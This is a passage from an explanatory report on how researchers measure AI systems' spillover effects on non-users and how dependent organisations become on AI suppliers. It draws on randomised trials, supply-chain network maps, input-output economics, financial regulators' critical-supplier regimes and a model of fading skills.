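The calculation also requires spillovers to stay within each city, an assumption that *Designs for Vaccine Studies* calls partial interference. If users in the first city also applied for jobs in the second and caused its non-users to lose 3 points, the true loss for non-users in the first city would be 11 points, but the comparison would still give 8. Remote jobs make spillover between cities more likely because applicants can compete for them from anywhere. Sometimes the population doesn't divide into separate groups. *Methods for Assessing Spillover in Network-Based Studies of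 HIV/AIDS Prevention* explains that if each person is affected by their own circle of contacts, those circles overlap, and researchers may not be able to assign them different levels of treatment.

### The French job-placement trial

Researchers can estimate all four effects by randomising twice, first choosing how many people in each area get the treatment and then choosing which people. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues did this with a French programme for long-term unemployed young graduates in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2012). Private agencies helped the graduates write CVs, find vacancies and prepare for interviews. Each caseworker had about 30 job seekers instead of the usual 120.

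Slides that the team presented in 2012 set out the design:

1. The researchers sorted 235 local employment offices into 47 sets of five similar ones.
2. Within each set, they randomly assigned one office to each of five treatment rates: 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent.
3. At each office, they randomly chose that share of eligible job seekers and offered them a place.

People at the offices with a rate of zero formed what the team called a "super control" group. Nobody eligible near them got extra help, so they could show what would have happened without the programme. The slides give these differences in the share of unemployed participants who had a lasting fixed-term job after six months:

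| | All | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offered a place, compared with others in the same areas | +2.8 points | +5.1 | +1.6 |
| Not offered a place, compared with super control | −0.9 | −3.9 | +0.8 |
| Offered a place, compared with super control | +1.9 | +1.2 | +2.4 |

Researchers running an ordinary trial would have had only the top row and would have reported a gain of 5.1 points for men. About three-quarters of that gap arose because men without a place did worse than they would have done elsewhere. The remaining 1.2 points are too small a difference to distinguish from chance.

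The evidence of harm to outsiders is weaker than the figure for men suggests. The researchers were surprised to find no such effect among women, and the loss for both sexes together could easily be chance. Still, men's losses were larger where jobs were harder to find, as one would expect if helping one applicant mainly moves her ahead of another. Men without a place lost 5.5 points in areas with weak job markets and 1.7 points in better ones, though the smaller loss could be chance. J-PAL's *Job Placement and Displacement* (2013), a summary of the research for policymakers, also reports that displacement was strongest where eligible people were competing for a limited number of jobs.

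According to an estimate in the slides, the programme led to about twice as many jobs as it took from other people. But the gains didn't last, and Crépon and colleagues concluded that the programme had very little net benefit.

The trial could also have missed losses among people outside it, such as older job seekers or those without degrees. Suppose a programme takes 100 jobs from other people. If 500 people compete for the same jobs, each person's chance of having a job falls by 20 percentage points. If 50,000 compete, it falls by 0.2 points, which an ordinary survey would probably not detect, even though 100 people have still lost a job. Many effects of AI on non-users could be spread this thinly, because a popular chatbot's users compete with almost everybody.

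### A chatbot in a Chinese hospital

*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the same approach in a trial of a medical chatbot at a public hospital in Sichuan. The researchers randomly divided 179 doctors into an exposed group of 117 and an unexposed group of 62. They then offered patients the chatbot before a random half of the appointments booked online with exposed doctors. Patients of unexposed doctors never got it.

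The chatbot usually warned patients about the risks of medicines but recommended diagnostic tests freely. Patients offered access to it were 4.6 percentage points less likely to get a prescription and 2.7 percentage points more likely to have a test than other patients of the same doctors.

Doctors could have carried these effects to other patients. For example, a doctor who keeps hearing objections to antibiotics might prescribe fewer to everyone. Chen and colleagues tested this by comparing patients who had no access themselves but saw exposed doctors with patients of unexposed doctors. They found no significant difference in prescriptions, tests or return visits. The difference between the two groups of doctors also disappeared once the experiment ended.

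The experiment by Chen and colleagues is good evidence that occasional contact with chatbot users didn't change how doctors treated other patients. But patients offered the chatbot used it before only 17.1 per cent of their visits, or 998 in all, which is eight or nine visits per exposed doctor in a month. A doctor might react differently if half of her patients arrived with the same advice, and Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to the level of use in their experiment.

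The trial also couldn't detect a spillover that affected the whole hospital equally. An increase of 2.7 percentage points over 5,828 visits is about 157 more visits with a test. If the laboratory was already busy, other patients may have waited longer for their results. Patients of exposed and unexposed doctors share the laboratory, so the delay would have affected both groups, and comparing them wouldn't reveal it. Researchers would need to compare several hospitals to measure the delay.

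### A bargaining game with AI helpers

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) looked for spillovers among people who bargain with one another. In groups of three, 243 people traded coloured chips whose value differed between players. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of AI help. An "advisor" suggested moves, a "coach" commented on the player's own plans, and a "delegate" acted for the player without asking for approval. Players could ignore the help and could not see whether others were using it.

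The researchers measured each player's gain from trading as a share of the most the whole group could have gained. In games with the AI delegate, players who never used it to make an offer averaged 0.218, compared with 0.179 for players in an earlier study without AI. This suggests that non-users gained because the delegate made better offers to them, and the researchers refer to "robust positive externalities" in the paper's introduction.

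The results don't support the word "robust". If there were no real effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about 5 per cent of the time, or about 16 per cent after the researchers corrected for making three such comparisons. Non-users in games with the advisor or the coach showed no clear gain or loss.

The result is even harder to interpret because players chose whether to use the delegate. Suppose half of all players are strong bargainers who score 0.24 without help and half are weak ones who score 0.12, for an average of 0.18. If five out of six people who refuse the delegate are strong bargainers, the non-users will average 0.22 even if the delegate has no effect on them.

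Something like this may have happened. Zhu and colleagues point out that players accepted about as many AI-written offers in games with the advisor as in games with the delegate, and the offers were about equally good. If good offers alone helped non-users, the advisor should have helped them too. Players who said they preferred no AI help also found the game less demanding, and players who found it less demanding tended to score higher. But the players who preferred no AI help had been less confident than the others before they started, which fits less well with the idea that they knew they were good at bargaining.

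The definition of a non-user causes another problem. Zhu and colleagues counted anyone who never used the AI to make an offer as a non-user, so some of these players may have used it to decide whether to accept one.

Randomising twice would avoid most of these difficulties. Researchers could randomly choose whether none, one or two of the three players in each group get the delegate, then randomly choose which players get it and require them to use it. The players without it would then be similar in every group, so any difference in their scores would come from what the others were using.

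### What surveys of awareness measure

Asking people whether AI affects them is much cheaper than running a trial, but it measures only the effects they perceive. In a Gallup survey in late 2024, nearly all American adults had recently used at least one common product with AI features, such as a weather app or a streaming service, but nearly two-thirds didn't realise they used AI products.

This result shows that many people use AI without recognising it, but not how much AI changed their lives. The survey also leaves out people affected by systems they never use. The self-employed applicant in the imagined city could correctly answer that she doesn't use the ranking model, and the survey would not record her loss.

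A survey that asks people whether AI affected them can miss people it did affect and count people it didn't. Suppose 1,000 people apply for flats and an AI ranking changes the outcome for 100 of them. Of those 100, 20 suspect that AI was involved, as do 180 of the other 900, perhaps because they have read about such systems in the news. The survey would find that 200 people think AI affected their application, twice the true number, but 180 of them would be mistaken, and 80 of the people it did affect would be missing. A newspaper story about rental software could raise the survey figure to 400 even if the ranking still affected only 100 applicants.

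People who deal with AI users every day may also misjudge how common AI use is. Chen and colleagues asked the doctors in their trial, who had not been told about the experiment, what share of their patients had used AI before coming in. Exposed doctors guessed 25.2 per cent on average, but records show that patients had used the hospital's chatbot before about 9 per cent of those doctors' visits in the study. Unexposed doctors guessed 16.2 per cent, although none of their patients had been given access to it. Some patients may have used other chatbots, so the guesses may be closer than they look.

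The two averages differ by 9 points, which is close to the recorded share. This may be partly luck, but it suggests that such surveys are much more useful for comparing people who were exposed with people who weren't than for drawing conclusions from either group alone. If everyone overestimates by about the same amount, the errors cancel in the comparison. Even then, the comparison measures how many people use AI, not how AI affects those who don't.

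Surveys of awareness are still useful, because people who don't know that a model ranked them are unlikely to use their legal right to an explanation.

### When nobody is unexposed

Every comparison so far needs people whom the system hasn't reached, or has reached less. Once a system is in use everywhere, there may be no such group. Sometimes a study can do without one, as when Bommasani and colleagues compared hiring results with a calculation of what independent decisions would have produced. More often, researchers have to look for a substitute.

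If use still varies from place to place, researchers can compare places with more exposure to places with less. In the two-city example, 38 per cent of non-users found work where a fifth of people used the system, and 30 per cent where four-fifths did. Extending a straight line through those points to zero use gives an estimate of about 41 per cent. But no city in the data has a rate of use near zero, so this is a guess. If the first few users took the jobs that were easiest to get, the true figure could be 45 per cent.

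#### Staggered rollouts

A system usually reaches some places before others, so researchers can compare places that have it with places that don't yet. If the letting agencies in the imagined city introduced the ranking model in one district a month, the districts without it would show what happened in its absence. The studies of American rents and German petrol prices also used uneven adoption.

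If agencies introduce the model first in the districts where demand is rising fastest, those districts will have longer queues whatever the model does. Choosing the order of districts at random would solve this. But applicants whom the model turned down could still look in the next district, where queues would then grow before agencies introduced the model there.

A rollout also limits how long researchers can compare districts with and without the model. If the last district gets the model after ten months, no district will be left for comparison when an effect that takes two years appears. Researchers therefore need to plan such a study before a system spreads, although few people have much reason to ask for one then.

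When an AI system is released worldwide, access to it varies less, so researchers have to assume more. *The Innovation Tax* (Kikuchi, 2026) uses ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to study 809 American financial institutions. It counts a bank as an adopter once the bank's official filings mention generative AI, so it could include banks that only want to impress investors and miss banks that use AI without mentioning it. To estimate spillovers, it assumes that banks of similar size affect each other most. It reports that adoption by some banks raised the profits of others, but this finding depends on connections between banks that were assumed, not observed.

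The paper also estimates that adopting AI reduced a bank's own return on equity, a measure of profit, by 4.28 percentage points. That estimate relies on a comparison with banks that hadn't adopted AI. If those banks gained from their rivals' adoption, as the spillover estimate implies, their profits don't show what would have happened without AI, and some of the adopters' apparent loss may actually be a gain for the other banks. The study is therefore weak evidence about banks, but it illustrates how interference can undermine a comparison even in a paper designed to measure interference.

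#### Outages and bans

An outage temporarily removes a system from people who already depend on it. Outages often happen at nearly random times, so their effects are easier to separate from those of other changes. If only one supplier fails, users can switch to a rival, so the outage also helps to distinguish the influence of that supplier's system from the influence of AI in general.

Removing a system doesn't return people to the situation before it arrived. Suppose a hospital discharged 35 patients an hour before it bought an AI system, discharges 40 with the system, and manages only 25 when the system fails. Judged by the outage, the system adds 15 discharges an hour, but the gain over the old arrangement is only 5. The other 10 reflect skills and staff that the hospital has lost since it bought the system.

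Short outages are also useless for studying slow effects. An employer who stopped hiring beginners because of AI won't start again during a three-hour outage, and people's vocabulary won't change back that quickly.

Government bans can last longer than outages. An order from Italy's data protection authority made ChatGPT unavailable there for about four weeks in spring 2023, and Chen and colleagues cite research that used the ban to study financial analysts. Researchers could compare Italy with countries that kept access, which they can't do in a worldwide outage. But some Italians could get round the ban, and four weeks is still a short time for measuring effects on jobs or rents.

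#### Simulation

Researchers can also simulate a population with and without the system. *Spillover benefit of pre-exposure prophylaxis for HIV prevention* does this for a medicine that prevents infection, using a model in which people form partnerships. The researchers could run a two-stage trial in the simulation, randomly assigning some groups to the treatment and then choosing who in those groups would receive it. They assumed that a person's outcome depended only on their own treatment and the share of people treated in their group.

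A simulation can include a world with no AI at all, which may no longer be possible in a real study, but its result can depend almost entirely on its builders' assumptions. In the town with 100 job seekers and 40 vacancies, half the job seekers used AI, and 50 per cent of those users found work. If the simulation keeps the number of jobs at 40, non-users' chance of finding work falls by 10 percentage points. If it lets employers create a new job for every extra good applicant, non-users' chance stays the same and 45 people find work. Running either version many more times would make its result more precise but no more likely to be correct.

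Real trials can help researchers choose between such assumptions. The French results, for example, suggest that a simulation of job seekers should allow more displacement where jobs are scarce. Researchers would still have to assume that an AI system displaces people in the same way as a caseworker does, and they could check this only where some people remain less exposed than others.

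## How dependence on a system is measured

Dependence on a system is how much a person or organisation would lose if the system stopped or its operator changed the terms, given the available substitutes. This loss hasn't happened yet, whereas studies of influence measure what a system has already changed. Researchers can rarely switch off a hospital's software to measure the loss directly, so they work from things they can observe, such as contracts, spending and staff skills.

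### Value and alternatives

The sociologist Richard Emerson set out the classic account of dependence in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). One party's dependence on another rises with how much it values what the other controls, and falls as the same thing becomes easier to get elsewhere. Emerson equated one party's power with the other's dependence, so an operator's power over a letting agency equals the agency's dependence on the operator.

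Emerson didn't provide a unit of measurement. A rough version in money is:

Dependence = value with the system − value with the best substitute + cost of switching

Suppose a hospital uses two AI services, one to draft letters and one to check doses of rare antidotes:

| | Drafting letters | Checking antidote doses |
|---|---|---|
| Uses per month | 30,000 | 4 |
| Value per month | €60,000 | €40,000 |
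| Value with the best substitute | €58,000 | €5,000 |
| Cost of switching | €3,000 | €50,000 |
| **Loss in the first month** | **€5,000** | **€85,000** |

The hospital uses the letter service 7,500 times as often as the dose checker, but losing the dose checker would cost it 17 times as much. Heavy use is therefore weak evidence of dependence. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) reports that a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found in 2024 that about three-quarters of British financial firms used AI. That figure doesn't show how many of those firms could manage without AI.

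Emerson described four ways to correct an unequal relationship. The letting agencies in the imagined city could learn to care less about fast rankings, find another supplier, make their business more valuable to the operator, or jointly refuse to buy on the operator's terms.

Renters can't do most of this because they don't choose the supplier. Their alternatives are other ways of getting a flat. If private landlords have plenty of vacancies, renters may depend very little on a model that the agencies can't do without. Renters with no private landlords to turn to depend heavily on the agencies, even if the agencies could replace the model in a day.

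### Counting ties between organisations

Researchers can map who supplies whom and look for organisations in important positions, though nobody has a list of what every organisation would lose without each of its suppliers. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest such map to cover AI companies' models, chips, data and money together.

The researchers began with 36 developers of large AI models and searched Google for each one, month by month from November 2022. They used a language model to extract the ties between organisations from over 13,000 news reports, press releases and other public documents. After removing unclear ties and rarely mentioned names, they had 4,520 actors and 37,472 ties, including sales, investments and partnerships.

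There are several ways to rank the actors in such a network. In an invented example, a chip maker supplies a data-centre company, which supplies two model developers, A and B. A sells to 10 letting agencies, and B sells to one software firm, which sells to 30 clinics.

| | Degree | Betweenness | Descendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | 1 | 0 | 44 |
| Data-centre company | 3 | 43 | 43 |
| Developer A | 11 | 20 | 10 |
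| Developer B | 2 | 62 | 31 |
| Software firm | 31 | 90 | 30 |

- Degree is the number of ties an organisation has.
- Betweenness counts the pairs of other organisations whose shortest connection runs through it.
- Descendants are all the organisations downstream of it, whether it supplies them directly or through others.

The software firm scores highest on degree and betweenness, but the chip maker, which has only one customer, is the only company whose failure could eventually reach everyone else.

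Two other measures depend more on an organisation's position. PageRank, which Google's founders devised to rank web pages, gives an organisation a high score if other high-scoring organisations have ties pointing to it. SpringRank treats each tie as a spring that pulls the supplier one level above its customer, and scores each organisation by the height at which it settles. The chip maker would have the highest score.

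In the real network, the leader also depends on the measure:

| Measure | Leader | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Degree | Google (1,345) | NVIDIA (1,163) |
| Betweenness | Google (0.163) | NVIDIA (0.120) |
| PageRank | OpenAI (0.051) | NVIDIA (0.044) |
| Descendants within two steps | NVIDIA (1,817) | Google (1,773) |
| SpringRank, supply ties only | TSMC (1.60) | Groq (1.41) |

The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures chips that NVIDIA and others design. It ranks highest on SpringRank because it sells to companies that supply many others. OpenAI's lead on PageRank may partly reflect how many important companies supply it and invest in it. In that case, its score would reflect OpenAI's dependence on other companies as much as their dependence on OpenAI.

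NVIDIA's lead on descendants depends on counting investments, partnerships and other ties as well as supplies. When Cen and colleagues counted only supplies, the top companies were nearly tied, with 1,019 descendants for Google, 1,018 for Amazon and 1,017 for NVIDIA. Stopping the count after two steps also hides the reach of companies far up the chain. In the invented network, the chip maker's descendants would fall from 44 to 3.

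None of these measures takes substitutes into account, so they cover only part of what Emerson meant by dependence. A company with 1,000 customers may be easier to replace than one with three. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, but it does not appear among the leaders on any of these measures because it sells those machines to only a few chip makers and the search began with model developers, several steps away from ASML.

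### How concentrated the network is

Cen and colleagues also measured how unequally ties are distributed among the 3,677 companies in the network. The best-connected tenth of companies have 80 per cent of the ties. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which measures market concentration, is 0.020 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 200 on the more familiar scale up to 10,000. Dividing 1 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score:

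| Part of the network | Companies | HHI | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ties | 3,677 | 0.020 | 51 |
| Computing and hardware | 740 | 0.054 | 18 |
| AI models | 1,204 | 0.036 | 28 |

Ties are spread very unevenly, especially in computing and hardware. But competition officials would consider an HHI of 200 or even 540 very low. These figures can't be read as market shares, because the network mixes many markets and counts each tie equally, whether it is a small trial or a contract worth billions. The researchers expect that weighting companies by revenue would show more concentration.

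The claim that concentration is rising is less convincing. The share of ties held by the top tenth of companies has generally risen since late 2023, but the equivalent number of equal companies has also risen, which means the HHI has fallen. Both can happen when many small companies join a network. For example, a network might grow from 10 companies with 10 ties each to 20 companies with 10 ties each and 180 with one tie each. The top tenth's share would rise from 10 to 53 per cent, and the equivalent number of equal companies would rise from 10 to 66. The network would be more unequal because of the newcomers, but no company at the top would have a larger share than before.

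The data also reflects how much publicity a tie receives. The searches were in English and were biased towards the companies they started from. About 80 per cent of the ties appear in only one document, and many private contracts presumably appear in none. A tie counts once for each month in which a document reports it, so the much-discussed link between Microsoft and OpenAI, which appears in 48 months, counts 48 times. A hospital's unpublicised ten-year contract with a software supplier may count once or not at all.

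The map is most useful for finding connections worth investigating, such as a data-centre company that serves both a hospital's main AI supplier and its backup supplier.

### Following the money

Economists can measure a supplier's importance by its sales. Input-output tables, which Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s, record what each industry buys from every other industry, so economists can use them to trace a service through several layers of customers.

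Suppose a region's food deliveries are worth €100 million a year. They need €50 million of haulage, and the hauliers need €5 million of AI scheduling. Shops buy no AI themselves, but every €100 of delivered food depends on €50 of haulage, a tenth of which is AI scheduling:

€100 × 0.5 × 0.1 = €5

In 1978, the economist Charles Hulten showed how to use such figures to estimate the effect of a disruption. Under Hulten's theorem, in an efficient economy, a small change in one supplier's productivity has this effect:

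Percentage change in output ≈ (supplier's sales ÷ total output) × percentage change in productivity

The AI service's sales are 5 per cent of output. If its productivity falls by 10 per cent, food deliveries fall by about 0.5 per cent, or €500,000. Extending the same calculation to a complete loss of the service gives a fall of €5 million. This is called a first-order estimate, because it assumes that each further fall in productivity of the same size reduces deliveries by the same amount.

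The true loss depends on whether the hauliers have a substitute and how much it costs. If they can't send out any lorries without the service, the region loses all €100 million. If they can buy a substitute at double the price, the loss is about €5 million, the extra amount they pay. This matches the first-order estimate only by coincidence, because a substitute at triple the price would cost an extra €10 million.

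In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (2019), David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi corrected the theorem for large shocks by accounting for how a supplier's share of sales changes during a disruption. If customers have no good substitute, they spend more and more on the service as it becomes harder to produce, so each further fall in productivity does more damage. If they have a good substitute, they switch to it and the damage levels off.

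The table below assumes that the hauliers have no substitute, but that the region can move workers and equipment from other parts of the chain into producing the AI service.

| Fall in the AI service's productivity | First-order estimate of lost output | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 4.8% |
| 90% | 4.5% | 31% |
| 99% | 5.0% | 83% |
| 100% | 5.0% | 100% |

If the AI service becomes 90 per cent less productive, it needs ten times as many resources. Producing the same amount of food then takes €95 million of other resources plus €50 million for the AI service, or €145 million. The region has only €100 million, so it can deliver 69 per cent as much food. The first-order estimate is accurate when the service gets slightly worse, but it greatly understates the loss when the service is missing. Baqaee and Farhi found that correcting for this underestimate roughly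 tripled the estimated effect of the 1970s oil shocks on world output.

Substitutes also take time to arrange. If deliveries stop for three weeks before the hauliers can use the substitute at double the price, the region loses about €5.8 million of food in those weeks and €4.7 million to extra costs over the rest of the year. This €10.5 million total leaves out most of the harm, since people who go without food for three weeks lose far more than its price.

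Spending can be a poor measure of dependence. The British government spends about £1 billion a year on cloud computing, less than 0.1 per cent of all public spending, but tax administration, defence and health services increasingly run on it. The chair of a parliamentary committee, quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s reliance on US cloud giants alarms its politicians* (2026), said that Amazon Web Services and Microsoft supply as much as 80 per cent of what the government buys, and that officials "don't know the exact level of dependence". To find out, they would have to ask each department how long it could keep working without its supplier and what switching to another would take.

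### Which suppliers regulators treat as critical

Financial regulators in the EU and the UK already make judgments of this kind. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires supervisors to consider how a large failure at a technology supplier would affect financial services, how important the supplier's customers are, whether they use it for critical functions, and how hard it would be to replace. These criteria resemble Emerson's two parts of dependence, but they apply to the whole financial system rather than one customer.

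The UK's finance ministry, HM Treasury, can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. According to Mondaq's *HM Treasury Makes First Designations Under UK CTP Regime*, the ministry generally acts on regulators' recommendations. Designated suppliers must manage risks to their critical services and communicate with regulators and customers, especially during a major incident.

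| Regime | Date | Designated suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| EU (DORA) | 2025 | 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Bloomberg, Google Cloud, IBM, Microsoft and Orange |
| UK | July 2026 | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle |
| UK | November 2026 | BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 |

The EU names come from National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*, and the UK names from International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services* and The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the UK list or the EU's first list. Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop AI models, but regulators chose them mainly as cloud suppliers. HM Treasury described the first four companies on the UK list as the largest cloud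 providers to the country's financial sector.

UK regulators oversee only the services that matter to the financial system, not a supplier's whole business. Suppose a bank uses an OpenAI model through Microsoft's cloud. Regulators could examine whether the cloud service would survive a fault, but they could not examine OpenAI's decision to withdraw the model. If the bank bought the model directly from OpenAI, their oversight might not cover the service at all, although the bank would still have to manage the risk.

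OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the UK designations, but that doesn't prove banks could easily do without them. The Paypers describes the designations as a rolling programme, and there is no legal limit on their number, according to HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026). Regulators may also know too little to judge. A bank may not know which models its own software suppliers use, and Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that no single company in an AI supply chain has a complete picture of it.

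The Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from major economies, has also warned about reliance on a few AI suppliers, Shelby notes. It can recommend how countries should respond but can't designate a supplier itself. The EU's supervisors issued a statement on advanced AI in July 2026, but addressed it to banks, insurers and other financial companies. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* explains that the statement created no new legal duties for AI suppliers, though their customers may demand more from them in contracts.

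Records of past failures also provide evidence. EU financial companies reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, of which about 29 per cent came from failures at outside suppliers, according to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA*. Two-thirds of all the incidents caused little or no disruption. These figures show how often suppliers fail and how well companies cope, but a supplier that has never failed doesn't appear in them, however much its customers rely on it.

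Plans for a supplier's failure usually assume that the service will stop, but Shelby argues that an AI model is more likely to keep answering while its answers get worse. For example, a lender might start serving a new group of customers whom its credit model scores inaccurately. The model would turn away people who could have repaid, but the lender would still meet a rule allowing at most four hours of downtime, because its computers would still be running. Regulators who want to protect those applicants would need to limit wrong decisions as well as hours offline.

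Both regimes also cover only finance. If one supplier's software prepared the discharge papers in every hospital in the country, its failure could harm thousands of patients, but that risk would not make it critical under either regime.

### Skills that fade

People can become more dependent on a system even when the supplier, the contract and the amount of use stay the same, because they forget how to work without it. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study when a group of workers could go back to working without AI.

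In the simplest version, everyone does the same task either with or without AI. The value of unaided work equals the worker's skill, which ranges from 0 to 1. Work done with AI has value b, regardless of the user's skill. Skill grows with practice and fades with AI use. Each worker occasionally looks at a colleague, and the better the colleague's results, the more likely the worker is to copy her method.

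A group of experts takes up AI only if b is above 1, which means that AI has to do better than they do. But a group that has lost its skills returns to unaided work only if b falls below a much lower threshold, roughly:

θ = ρ ÷ (1 + ρ)

ρ measures how fast people relearn a skill compared with how often they change their way of working. If ρ is 0.4, θ is about 0.29, or 0.32 when people copy successful colleagues more strongly. A group of experts would therefore never adopt an AI service worth 0.6, but a group already using it would not give it up.

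Going back to unaided work is hard because people must start again as beginners. In an example where workers reconsider their methods about once a week and skills take about five weeks to adjust, someone who has lost all her skill needs nearly five weeks of practice before her unaided work is worth 0.6. Until then she does worse than her colleagues who use AI, so few of them copy her, and she may return to using it.

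How fast people relearn skills determines whether a group can recover from dependence. When Lambiotte doubled that speed, the threshold rose from 0.32 to 0.49. How fast skills fade doesn't affect the threshold, because people who have lost all their skills start from zero either way. It does affect how easily a group becomes dependent.

A temporary advantage can be enough to keep groups using AI after the advantage ends. In simulations where workers occasionally tried the other method at random, Lambiotte temporarily raised b from 0.6 to 1.2, as a supplier might by cutting its prices, then returned it to 0.6. None of the 20 simulated groups stayed with AI after 15 weeks at the higher value, but 30 per cent did after 16 weeks and all did after 17. When skills faded four times as fast, 11 weeks were enough.

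The model also suggests that common measures of dependence can mislead. Some simulated groups started with the same share of workers using AI, 70 per cent, and the same average skill, 0.6. They returned to unaided work if enough of the skill belonged to people who still worked without AI, but became wholly dependent if it belonged mostly to AI users, whose skills were fading. A survey of how many staff use AI, combined with an average test score, would not have distinguished these groups at the start.

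Lambiotte did not fit the model to real data, so its weeks and thresholds are only illustrations. Workers in the model also choose their own methods and don't plan ahead, whereas a hospital's managers can require staff to practise. But there is some evidence that the underlying problem is real. The paper cites research which found that experienced doctors who perform endoscopies lost skill after routinely using AI.

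A hospital could measure its dependence on an AI system by having staff work without it for a few hours every few months and recording how many patients they discharge. If they discharged 25 patients an hour one year and 18 the next, the hospital would have become more dependent on the system, even if its use of AI hadn't changed.
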